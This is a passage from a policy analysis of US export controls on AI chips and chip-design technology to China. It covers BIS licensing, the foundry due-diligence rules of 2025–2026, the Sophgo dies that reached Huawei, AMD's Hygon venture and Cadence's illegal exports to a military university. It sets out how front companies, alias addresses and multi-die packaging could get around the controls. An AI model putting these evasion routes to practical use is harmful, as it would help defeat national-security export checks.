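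The suppliers did not publish how many projects they had to stop supporting. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said in September 2025 that the restrictions had disrupted "design starts" in China, meaning that customers had begun fewer new chips. This is evidence of an effect on new projects, but Ghazi was explaining disappointing results and also gave other reasons for them.

BIS can also target EDA exports more narrowly. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting EDA products without a licence and agreed to penalties and forfeitures totalling about $140 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS had found that Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution on the Entity List. Exports to the university already required a licence. BIS also cited military use in its May letters, but those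 letters stopped sales to thousands of engineers with no known connection to the army.

### Speed, oversight and what cannot be undone

BIS's approaches differ in how long a company had to wait, what BIS could learn and which work could continue. The H100 authorisation of 2022 is the best-documented individual permission for a chip still in development.

| Approach | Wait before work could continue | What BIS could learn | Work that could continue |
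|---|---|---|---|
| Individual permission (H100, 2022) | About six days after the letter | What Nvidia described in its request, and any reports BIS required | Transfers needed to develop one chip |
| Temporary general licence (2022) | None | Recipients' names and addresses, if it asked for the records | Assembly, testing and distribution for customers outside China |
| Gate-all-around general licence (2024) | None | Annual reports, and notice when covered employees leave | Existing projects in friendly countries, and work by existing staff |
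| EDA letters (2025) | 34 to 40 days, until BIS withdrew them | What suppliers disclosed in any licence applications | Use of software that customers already had |

Other companies could probably expect to wait longer for individual permission than the six days Nvidia waited. Nvidia was a large company with an urgent and well-publicised problem, and the ordinary procedure allows 90 days. BIS expected the October 2022 controls to bring in about 1,700 more licence applications a year, and it could not have handled each of them in a week. Miller & Chevalier report that average processing slowed in 2025 and early 2026, which they attribute partly to staff turnover and a government shutdown. A general licence spares companies this wait, so it suits cases where many companies do similar, fairly harmless work.

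A company that already holds an individual licence also has some protection when the rules change. BIS confirmed in its 2022 FAQs that existing licences for newly controlled items remained valid until they expired, unless it took action on a particular licence. A company that had never needed a licence had no such protection, so a new rule could interrupt its project while one that BIS already considered sensitive continued.

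BIS can end that protection by changing its decision about the recipient. Its "validated end-user" scheme let some factories in China receive certain controlled goods without individual licences, but BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the scheme, effective at the end of 2025. A factory that had planned several years of upgrades around that status then needed licences for those upgrades.

BIS gets the most information from an individual application, and gets it before the company transfers anything. It got the least from the 2022 general licence. Annual reports on gate-all-around technology are a compromise, but a company could send process documents in January and not report them until the following year, when BIS could still investigate and punish a breach but could no longer stop the transfer.

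None of these approaches removes knowledge that someone already has. BIS accepted this in the same FAQs, writing that a person who has received controlled technology "retains knowledge" of it. A foreign employee who lawfully received the technology before a new control therefore needs no licence for what she already knows. If the control covers deemed exports, however, she does need one before receiving different technology, even under the same classification. This divides a project at the date of the rule, which is awkward for engineers because each week's design builds on the last. A new test result, for example, may be of little use without last month's layout and may reveal errors in it.

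The general licence for gate-all-around staff avoids this division by letting existing employees receive later versions as well. A foreign engineer can therefore keep learning for as long as she stays. But if BIS had cut her off in September 2024, her employer might have had to move her to other work or dismiss her, and she could have taken what she knew to a competitor, perhaps in China. An employer that keeps her can still watch for unauthorised copying and report her departure. Whether the licence is safer than cutting her off depends on how much more she will learn and how likely she was to leave, and BIS would have had to guess at both.

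The temporary licences for assembly and testing carry a smaller risk of this kind, because a factory that mounts chips on boards learns little about how to design them. When the first licence expired, the factories kept what they had learned from the test specifications, but much of that would have been about particular products.

A supplier can take away access to design software, since the program stops working when its key expires. When a technology licence expires, the recipient still has the files and the understanding. An abrupt stop can therefore do more damage to a project that depends on rented software than to one that depends on knowledge its engineers already have. For the same reason, the stop's effect on the current project largely ends when BIS restores access.

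The effect on customers' later choices may last longer. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that its restrictions might help Chinese suppliers fill gaps in the market, and said it had aimed its list-based controls at products that China could not make itself. A 40-day stop gives Chinese chip designers a reason to invest in domestic EDA software, but once it ends they can use American software until the domestic versions are good enough.

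## Who controls a chip between the design file and the finished package?

A company that designs an AI chip usually hires a foundry to make the wafers, each holding dozens or hundreds of dies, and often hires an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) to package the dies. The designers might work in Shenzhen, the foundry in Taiwan and the packager in Malaysia, so a chip can go from design to finished package without entering the United States. BIS still requires licences for many of these steps, and since January 2025 it has relied heavily on foundries and packagers to work out which steps need one.

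### American tools, foreign dies

Export controls ordinarily apply to items leaving a country. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS also claims authority over certain items made abroad with U.S. technology, software or equipment. The rule for advanced chips, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, dates from October 2022.

A foreign-made item can qualify because of the software used to create it. If engineers in Shenzhen draw a layout with American design software, the layout is a direct product of that software. An item can also qualify because of the factory that made it. If an essential machine in the plant is a product of U.S. technology, what the plant makes also qualifies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers on its wafers, so its dies meet this condition. The item must also be in a covered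 category of the control list, for example as a 3A090 chip or the technology to make one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes making chips above the thresholds without U.S. technology, software and tools as "extremely challenging".

The rule also depends on the item's destination. The 2022 version covered chips bound for China. BIS later extended it to other country groups and, in January 2025, to the whole world. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026.

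Not every shipment subject to the EAR needs a licence. If TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan and Nvidia sells it to a French cloud company, the chip is subject to the EAR, but the sale ordinarily needs no licence. The French company would need one to resell the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, even if neither the company nor the chip had ever been in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that mounting the chip on a foreign-made board or server does not change this.

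Another branch of section 734.9(h) covers technology that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country has developed for the production of a mask, wafer or die. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen designs a 3A090 chip with its own engineers and American design software. The firm needs a BIS licence to send the layout file to a foundry in Taiwan, even though no American contributed to the architecture, because the file is a direct product of U.S. software.

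This reverses the usual direction of a technology control, because the information is leaving China. BIS has little reason to keep a Chinese design from Taiwanese engineers, so the purpose is presumably to stop the order at tape-out, before the foundry makes any masks. Without this branch, BIS would depend on catching the finished dies on their way back to China, and they are small, valuable and easy to hide.

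But the control on the design file applies only if the chip exceeds the 3A090 limits. A firm that wants its chip made can tell the foundry that the chip is within those limits, and until 2025 the foundry often had little evidence beyond that claim.

### The Sophgo dies

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has been on the Entity List since 2019. Since 2020 a separate foreign direct product rule has barred foundries that use U.S. equipment from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor.

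TSMC informed the U.S. government. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, because the die matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List. Of the 16, 14 were in China and two in Singapore.

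Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that, according to government sources, Huawei already had more than two million of the dies. The following month, Reuters quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's order and had probably gone to Huawei. Huawei's later Ascend 910C processor contains two such dies, so that many dies would be enough for roughly 1 million to 1.5 million processors, minus any that failed in packaging.

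Both figures are estimates, not counts from shipping records. Allen relied on unnamed officials, and TSMC has not published a total. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the 879,868 AI chips that BIS had approved for sale to China by May 2026. The comparison is rough because an approved H200 is a complete and faster processor, while these were bare dies that still needed memory and packaging.

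TSMC had already received some guidance on orders like this one. In October 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must investigate before proceeding. BIS later concluded that the guidance was not enough, because a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies just below that threshold and have another company package them into something more powerful.

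Foundries also could not easily check a chip's performance. According to BIS, a contract may forbid the foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. BIS therefore looked for facts that the customer could not easily misstate. The foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and it and the packager can together work out the number of transistors. BIS published its new rule on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31.

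### A presumption for the foundry to rebut

The rule applies to any logic chip that a foundry makes on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or OSAT that wants to export, reexport or transfer such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and that the customer designed or marketed it for data centres. Unless the company can rebut this presumption, it must meet every licence requirement for an AI chip.

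The words about data centres bring many consumer products under the presumption. Under a note to the 3A090 entry, a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 is outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b if nobody designed or marketed it for data centres. A games-console processor with a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 6.7 is therefore uncontrolled, although its numbers would otherwise put it in 3A090.a. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, cites this exclusion to explain why the presumption is "a big deal". A foundry cannot use the exclusion for the console chip until it has rebutted the presumption.

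Under the January 2025 text, a foundry or packager could do that with any one of three statements:

- **The designer's datasheet.** A company that BIS has "approved", or that counts as "authorised", states the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures show that the chip is not in 3A090.a.
- **The foundry's count.** The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms the number of transistors in the finished package.
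- **The packager's count.** An OSAT on a BIS list packages the die and confirms the same number.

The two counts use the same thresholds. A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes. A package without high-bandwidth memory can have up to 35 billion if exported in 2027, and up to 40 billion if exported in 2029 or later. BIS presumably raised the limits because ordinary chips gain transistors every few years. The printed text gives no figure for 2028. The natural reading seems to be 35 billion, but a cautious foundry would check with BIS.

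A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. This estimate is usually too high, because real chips pack transistors less densely than the process allows. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the foundry may count more precisely by running standard design software on the layout file, provided its contract allows this.

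The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. A designer that receives its finished chips and then sells them classifies them by their actual performance. BIS put the burden on foundries because few companies can make such chips, while many design them.

### Two dies, one threshold

The first of two imaginary dies is a processor for security cameras. Its manufacturing process fits up to 100 million transistors in a square millimetre, and the die measures 120 square millimetres, so it has an estimated 12 billion transistors. It performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 40 × 8 = 320, a fifth of the lowest 3A090 limit. It has no high-bandwidth memory.

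The foundry must still presume that the camera chip is an AI chip for data centres, because the process is well below 16 nanometres. In 2025 it could rebut the presumption easily. For a Dutch designer that counted as authorised, a datasheet with the TPP was enough. For a Malaysian start-up, the foundry could package the die in Taiwan and confirm that its 12 billion transistors were below the limit of 30 billion. Even a Chinese start-up could have its camera chip made in this way.

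The other die belongs to a customer with something to hide. It measures 260 square millimetres and is made on the same process, so it has an estimated 26 billion transistors. Its TPP is 1,500, which gives a performance density of 1,500 ÷ 260, or about 5.8. The die on its own is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so the customer can hand over an accurate datasheet.

But the customer plans to put four of these dies in one package with high-bandwidth memory. The package would have a TPP of 6,000, over the 4,800 limit, and 104 billion transistors. If the foundry or an approved OSAT does the packaging, it will see all four dies and cannot confirm a transistor count below 30 billion. If the customer wants the bare dies sent to an unlisted packager, nobody whose count BIS accepts will see the finished package, and the foundry must treat the dies as AI chips from the start.

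This is why BIS counts transistors in the final package. The threshold is crude because it doesn't reflect what the transistors do, and a large network switch may contain more of them than a small AI accelerator. An honest designer whose chip is wrongly flagged usually has to complete some paperwork. A customer who wants to pass off the four-die package as harmless would need help from a listed packager, which would risk losing its status and much of its business.

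For a larger camera chip, the result can depend on how the transistors are counted. At 320 square millimetres, the chip would have an estimated 32 billion transistors and would fail in 2026. If the design software counted only 27 billion in the layout, the chip would pass. From January 2027, it would also pass on the rough estimate, as long as it had no high-bandwidth memory.

### Approved and authorised designers

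BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Qualcomm, Google's parent Alphabet, Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, and less obvious names such as Boeing and the payments company Block. It also approved 24 OSATs, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. Approval applies to the company, so an approved designer's datasheet counts for every chip it designs.

Other companies can apply to join either list. The applicant must describe its ownership, any links to governments or armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to work on. It must also agree to let U.S. officials inspect its premises. A committee of several departments weighs the applicant's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and the strength of export controls in its home country. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply, because BIS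 believes it could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorised designers get the same benefit without having been vetted. For now the category covers designers headquartered in Taiwan or a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. The designer must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there, and it must agree to give the foundry certain information. The foundry reports this to BIS every quarter, along with the name and quantity of each chip.

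The foundry must also answer 21 questions about the designer, including whether it lacks a website, is paying more than the market price, or has managers or technical leaders who overlap with those of a company on a U.S. screening list. A "yes" is a red flag that the foundry has to resolve. A well-prepared front company could pass most of these checks by renting an office and registering a domain name. The question about technical leaders would be harder to evade, because someone has to be able to discuss the design with the foundry's engineers.

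The location test could matter a great deal for a company that runs projects from several countries. A German chipmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai cannot be an authorised designer because it is in a D:5 country. It could still apply for the approved list, because the January 2025 text bars companies from that list based only on where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered.

The rule is less clear when the German parent writes the architecture and the Shanghai office does the layout. BIS defined five new terms in the rule, including "front-end fabricator", but did not define "designer". Custom chips raise the same problem. Broadcom and Marvell, both on the approved list, turn other companies' architectures into finished layouts. If they count as the designers, a customer that BIS has never vetted could have its chip made based on their datasheets. Broadcom would presumably want to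 know who the customer was before signing, but the presumption does not specify whose name a foundry should check.

BIS intended the authorised category to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have needed a pending application for approval to keep its status, and even then could have kept it only for a limited time. Six days before that deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and lead to 20 more approved designers.

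BIS has described the 180-day limit in two ways. Its summary of the extension says applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after December 31, 2026, or until June 29, 2027. Under the regulation, the status ends 180 days after the company submitted its application. A South Korean start-up that applied on October 1, 2026, would therefore lose its status on March 30, 2027. One that applied in June 2026 and was still waiting for a decision would lose it at the new year, so a company that applied promptly could be worse off than one that waited until December. BIS can avoid this by deciding early applications first.

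### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS narrowed these options with an interim final rule that changed what foundries and packagers may do for designers. Most public attention went to the rule's new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

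According to the National Law Review, foundries can no longer use their own transistor count or the packager's to rebut the presumption if the chip's designer is located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or has its ultimate parent in one of those places. In those cases, only a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer can rebut it. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that this gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that seek to use advanced factories in third countries.

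The other change is a new licence requirement in section 744.23 for chips in 3A090.a whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, whatever the destination. Previously, a foundry in Taiwan could usually ship an unapproved company's AI chip to Japan or Germany without a licence.

Suppose the Malaysian start-up designed the harmless camera chip. Under the changes, the foundry must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item, and it can no longer point to the 12 billion transistors to show otherwise. The start-up is not approved, and it cannot be authorised because Malaysia is outside the listed groups. The foundry therefore has to treat a chip with a TPP of 320 as an AI processor from an unapproved designer, and on a strict reading it needs a licence to send the chip anywhere, even to a camera factory in Japan.

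The first reports suggest that foundries did read the rule strictly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC put several shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked whether they complied. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected processors for smartphones, consumer electronics and self-driving cars, and would hit start-ups in many Asian countries. The presumption for 16-nanometre chips had been in force since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The change in November was that TSMC lost the easy way to rebut it.

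Such a hold may be brief if the designer turns out to be authorised and only has to send a datasheet, but it could last much longer for a Chinese company. Before November, a foundry could clear a Chinese designer's phone or car chip with either of the two transistor counts. It could not use the designer's datasheet, because BIS does not let Chinese companies be approved or authorised. Now that foundries can't use the counts for these designers, the designers depend on licences.

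According to Morrison Foerster, the rule had a conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments already in transit. The clause did not cover wafers still being processed at a foundry, which takes around three months for an advanced wafer. A designer in Singapore whose wafers were in production on November 19 had therefore paid for dies that the foundry might not be able to release.

South Korean companies may also lose business, according to 이 (2026) in the Electronic Times article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Foundries such as Samsung's had relied on approved packagers to process orders quickly from designers in third countries. 이 says the change is meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries.

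That purpose fits what BIS wrote in January 2025 about Chinese companies using intermediaries and shell companies. A front company in Singapore could have ordered the 26-billion-transistor die, had it packaged alone by a listed OSAT, and obtained a truthful transistor count. The recipients could then have connected many of these packages on a board, though it is less clear how they could have combined them into one processor as good as the four-die version. BIS has not published evidence of how often anyone did this, so the argument for the change is stronger on motive than on the number of cases. The change also burdens every small designer in the listed countries, including those with no connection to China.

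BIS also interpreted an older restriction on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes BIS's view that this wording has always covered chips that such an entity buys, directly or indirectly, even if someone else receives them. A Chinese designer therefore could not avoid the restriction by having a foundry in Taiwan deliver its AI chips to a partner's data centre in Europe. BIS advised companies that had read the wording more narrowly to disclose their past shipments.

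### Israel

Israel is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, so its chip designers are not treated like Dutch or South Korean ones, despite the country's large chip-design industry and close security ties with the United States. Taiwan is not in those groups either, but BIS named it separately in the rule. Holland & Knight single out Israel as the notable case and warn that its designers of advanced chips will "immediately experience disruption" unless BIS has already approved them.

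Suppose an Israeli start-up has designed a data-centre processor with a TPP of 6,000. TSMC has finished the wafers, and an OSAT elsewhere in Taiwan will package them. Before November, the start-up could have completed the chip without a licence from BIS. Now TSMC needs one even to hand the dies to the packager, because the requirement covers transfers within Taiwan. The packager needs permission to send the finished processors to Israel or to a customer in Germany.

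An Israeli subsidiary of an approved company is probably in a better position. Nvidia, Intel and Amazon all have large design teams in Israel, and a foundry would presumably accept the parent's datasheet, although the approved list names only the parent. The rule therefore favours Israeli engineers who work for a large American company over those who have started their own, and it may give Israeli founders a reason to move their headquarters.

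For an Israeli company with an ordinary chip, the answer depends on the wording of the amended note to 3A090.a. Israel is in Country Group D:4, which the National Law Review lists among the groups whose designers can no longer rely on transistor counts. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the affected designers as those in destinations "which face a license requirement" for advanced chips, and it exempts Israel from that requirement because Israel is also in the more trusted group A:6. If that description is accurate, an Israeli camera chip with 12 billion transistors can still pass on that count, but not if the note covers all of D:4 without exempting Israel. A designer should check the note before booking time at a foundry.

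Approval would solve the problem in either case, and the published criteria don't exclude Israeli companies. But BIS would be considering an Israeli company's request at the same time as those of European, Japanese and South Korean designers whose temporary status is about to expire. Companies and their lawyers can send BIS comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Israel's position is an obvious subject to raise.

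### Who can still finish a chip

In December 2026, whether a designer could get an unfinished chip made and packaged depended mainly on where the designer was headquartered and whether BIS had approved it.

| Designer | Ordinary phone or camera chip, 16 nm or below | AI chip in 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | Datasheet is enough | No licence under the designer rule, but the usual rules on destination and customer apply |
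| Authorised, such as a Dutch or South Korean start-up | Datasheet is enough, with quarterly reports by the foundry | Same as for an approved designer, until the status ends |
| Independent company in Israel | Transistor count, if BIS still accepts it | Licence, unless BIS approves the designer |
| Independent company in Malaysia or Singapore | Licence, unless BIS approves the designer | Licence, unless BIS approves the designer |
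| Company headquartered in China | Licence, with no possibility of approval | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse |

Approved and authorised designers have a further advantage when they use packagers in Southeast Asia. BIS now requires a licence to send AI chips to Malaysia, but it kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send advanced chips, software and technology to a private firm that will develop, produce or store such items. The firm must not be located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and for 3A090.a chips the designer must be approved or authorised. According to the National Law Review, the exception remains available in some circumstances for the five newly restricted countries. An approved American designer could therefore probably have its dies packaged in Malaysia without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian designer might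 need one to use a packaging plant in its own country.

Neither status replaces the hardware and technology licences that a designer needs to finish a chip in China. The foundry rules are about whether a chip is what its designer claims. With a company like Nvidia, BIS already knows what the chip is and instead has to judge what engineers in China would learn by working on it.

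## Have technology transfers given Chinese firms chip-design ability?

A Chinese company can sell a good processor based on an American design without being able to design the next one. One can judge what its engineers learned only from what they built after the American help ended, and few transfers are documented well enough for that. The best-documented case involves the American chipmaker AMD.

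### AMD and Hygon

In April 2016 AMD announced a joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to develop server chips for the Chinese market. According to *China Calling* (Smith, 2016), AMD would contribute x86 and system-on-a-chip designs and substantial engineering help, while THATIC would provide the money and the remaining technical resources. x86 is the instruction set that most personal computers and servers use. AMD expected $293 million in licence fees plus royalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*.

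The venture had two operating companies in Chengdu, HMC and Hygon. AMD owned 51% of HMC and 30% of Hygon, and THATIC owned the rest, as bit-tech (2019) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes HMC as engaged in chip production and Hygon, in which AMD held only a minority stake, as the company that designs x86 chips. In June 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported claims by current and former national-security officials that AMD had chosen this structure to sidestep U.S. regulations. AMD told the newspaper that it had structured the ventures to comply with them, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*.

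AMD licensed Zen, the architecture behind its Ryzen and Epyc processors. It announced the venture in 2016 and first sold a Zen chip in 2017, so it may have shared parts of the design before it had a finished Zen product.

AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, said in a statement reproduced in full by Tom's Hardware that AMD had briefed the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies from 2015 onwards and that none had objected. He said that before the transfer, Commerce had told AMD that the technology "was not restricted or otherwise prohibited from being transferred". Fortune (2019) summarised this as approval by the Commerce Department, but Wolin's words suggest instead that AMD did not need a licence. If that is what Commerce meant, no departments assessed THATIC's plans in a licence review, and BIS attached no conditions. The "significant protections" against misuse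 and reverse engineering that Wolin said AMD had added would then have been AMD's own measures.

The *Journal* also reported that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. AMD reportedly refused because the committee had no jurisdiction over joint ventures. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wolin, since officials can seek a review without having objected to the deal. Emails between AMD's lawyers and Commerce might show what each side understood. Reynolds (2019), in *Email Records between AMD Counsel and Department of Commerce*, requested these emails from the government, but only for 2017 to 2019, and AMD says Commerce had given its answer before then.

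Hygon's first processors, called Dhyana, gave little evidence of the company's own design ability. eWeek reported in 2018 that the only real differences from AMD's Epyc chips were a family number and a manufacturer's code stored in the chip. According to heise online's *Hygon C86-5G*, AMD had licensed complete first-generation Epyc processors.

On June 24, 2019, BIS added THATIC, Hygon and HMC to the Entity List. It also added Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker that, according to BIS, owned a majority of THATIC and had publicly acknowledged military customers. BIS said the ownership ties created a significant risk of activities contrary to U.S. security, but it did not accuse Hygon of misusing AMD's technology. From that day, AMD needed a licence to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and applications faced a presumption of denial. AMD said it had taken steps to stop technology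 transfers.

The listing came late in the relationship. Weeks earlier, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had told Tom's Hardware that AMD was not licensing any newer designs to the venture. AMD had by then recorded $286 million in licensing revenue from the venture, close to the $293 million it had expected: $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first three months of 2019. If AMD received the money as it delivered the technology, Hygon already had nearly everything it had paid for.

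Hygon also kept the processor technology that AMD had licensed to it. bit-tech expected the export-control listing, in theory, to block Hygon from producing its chips. Three years later, Hygon sold shares on Shanghai's STAR Market. In its stock-listing notice, published by the China Securities Journal (2022), it said that AMD no longer provided technical services but that nobody had stopped it from using the licensed technology. Hygon said it had developed its later products itself. It had made its first annual profit in 2021, on revenue of 2.31 billion yuan. But it warned investors that it might lose the use of the licensed technology, or might not have built up enough core technology of its own.

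### What Hygon designed next

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker readies 128-core, 512-thread CPU with AVX-512 and 16-channel DDR5-5600 support* compares Hygon's server processors by generation. A thread is a stream of instructions, and many processors run two on each core so that less of the core sits idle.

| Generation | Cores | Threads per core | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Dhyana) | 32 | 2 | 8 channels of DDR4-2666 |
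| Second | 32 | 2 | Not listed |
| C86-3G | 32 | 2 | DDR4-3200 |
| C86-4G | 64 | 2 | 12 channels of DDR5-4800 |
| C86-5G | 128 | 4 | 16 channels of DDR5-5600 |

Hygon's processors had the same number of cores for three generations. The fourth generation had twice as many and supported newer memory that AMD's first Zen processors did not. Hygon's engineers must have done substantial work of their own, but the changes don't show that they could design a core. A company can take a core it already has, put more copies in the package and add new memory controllers, some of which it can buy as ready-made designs.

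Reports disagree about whether the fourth generation went further than this. TweakTown's *China's new Hygon C86-7490*, which relies partly on a leaker, reports that a 64-core Hygon processor uses a customised version of the original Zen core. Tom's Hardware interprets Hygon's roadmap as a sign that the company stopped using AMD's architecture with the C86-4G, which also has 64 cores. Hygon benefits if the second account is believed, because it sells to Chinese state-linked buyers who want domestic technology. An independent analysis of the core's internal layout could show which account is correct.

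The C86-5G is better evidence of design ability, if Hygon's description of its four-thread cores is accurate. A core that runs four threads has to keep four sets of registers and share its execution units, caches and queues without one thread crowding out the others. Engineers cannot build such a core by placing more copies of an old two-thread core on a chip. According to Ubergizmo (2026), Hygon launched the processor with a claimed gain of more than 15% in instructions completed per clock cycle and a claimed peak speed of 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Hygon has not disclosed the design of the core.

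In the seven years between the Entity List rule and the C86-5G, Hygon could hire experienced engineers, spend its revenue on research and study newer processors sold on the open market. *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (2024), a Chinese broker's report, says that Hygon "digested and absorbed" AMD's technology and can now develop new generations independently. That is plausible, though a broker that recommends shares is not a neutral judge of engineering. The transfer saved Hygon the years it would have needed to develop a first competitive x86 core, and gave it a product to sell while its engineers learned. Outsiders don't know how much of the latest core derives from what AMD taught them.

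Hygon's AI accelerators are even harder to trace to AMD. The broker says the first of them should reach at least 40% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 and that the software resembles Nvidia's. The deal AMD announced in 2016 was for x86 server chips, so neither its published terms nor the later statements explain where the accelerator designs came from.

Today's controls on AI chips would not necessarily stop a similar deal. A processor that performs ten trillion 64-bit operations per second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 640, well below the lowest 3A090 limit of 1,600. The control on technology for 3A090 chips would therefore not apply unless the processor ran much faster at lower precision. BIS would have to rely on the Entity List or on other Commerce Control List entries, such as the one for powerful processor cores.

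### Cadence, a military university and Phytium

Cadence, an American company, broke the law by sending electronic design automation (EDA) products to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) without a licence. NUDT, which China's Central Military Commission oversees, has been on the Entity List since February 2015 because it used American processors to build its Tianhe supercomputers, which the U.S. government believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. From then on, Cadence needed a licence to send NUDT any of its EDA products.

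Instead, Cadence kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center. Cadence's database listed the customer at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, one character different from 54 Deya Road, an address on the university's campus. In the July 2025 charging document, *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors described how employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed equipment on the campus while university staff downloaded software and chip designs from Cadence's websites. Some of the employees hid the customer's identity from Cadence's export compliance staff, and some also earned commissions on their sales.

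Prosecutors in the Cadence case counted at least 56 unlawful exports between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 17 were software sales, 10 were hardware sales, 22 were hardware loans, and 7 were sales of design technology, meaning ready-made circuit blocks that a customer can place in its own chip. The department's case page lists 59 exports, with no explanation of the difference. Prosecutors valued the exports at about $45.3 million, including hardware that Cadence only lent.

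None of it was technology for advanced AI chips, and the exports were illegal because of who received them. The software and circuit blocks that prosecutors classified fell under 3D991 and 3E991, the entries named in BIS's May 2025 letter to Cadence. Some of the items had no specific entry on the control list.

In September 2020 Cadence ended its dealings with the CAD centre because of the link to the university. The next month it agreed to let the centre transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that, according to public reports at the time, supplied processors for the Tianhe supercomputers. Cadence had checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity, and Phytium was not yet on the Entity List. But Cadence now knew that earlier exports under those contracts had reached the university illegally, and the EAR forbid dealing in items known to have been exported illegally. Cadence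 transferred more software and circuit designs between November 2020 and February 2021, then stopped at the end of March, about a week before BIS listed Phytium.

Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the Justice Department and BIS a net $140.6 million, according to *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, an alert by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues from the law firm Fenwick. That is roughly three times the value of what the university received.

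Prosecutors did not name any chip that the university or Phytium designed with Cadence's products. The university did design chips in those years, and its own Matrix-2000 accelerators later replaced Intel's in the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The charges do not show whether Cadence's software contributed to those accelerators. Hardly anyone designs a modern processor without this kind of software, so Cadence's products probably helped with some design work.

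The university kept obtaining such products under another name for more than five years, which suggests they are valuable to a military customer. The case is weaker evidence that the university learned to design chips. A team that buys a finished memory interface completes its chip sooner but learns less than a team that designs its own, and it may need the supplier again for the next generation. BIS had not approved any of these exports, so they weren't a failure of licensing, but they expose a weakness that licensed transfers share. BIS depends on the exporter's account of who will receive the technology, and here the exporter's own sales staff were deceiving the colleagues responsible for checking.

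### What Arm withheld from Alibaba

Arm, a British company, designs processor cores that other companies build into their chips. Some customers license a finished core, while others license only the instruction set, the list of basic commands the processor can carry out, and design their own core to run it.

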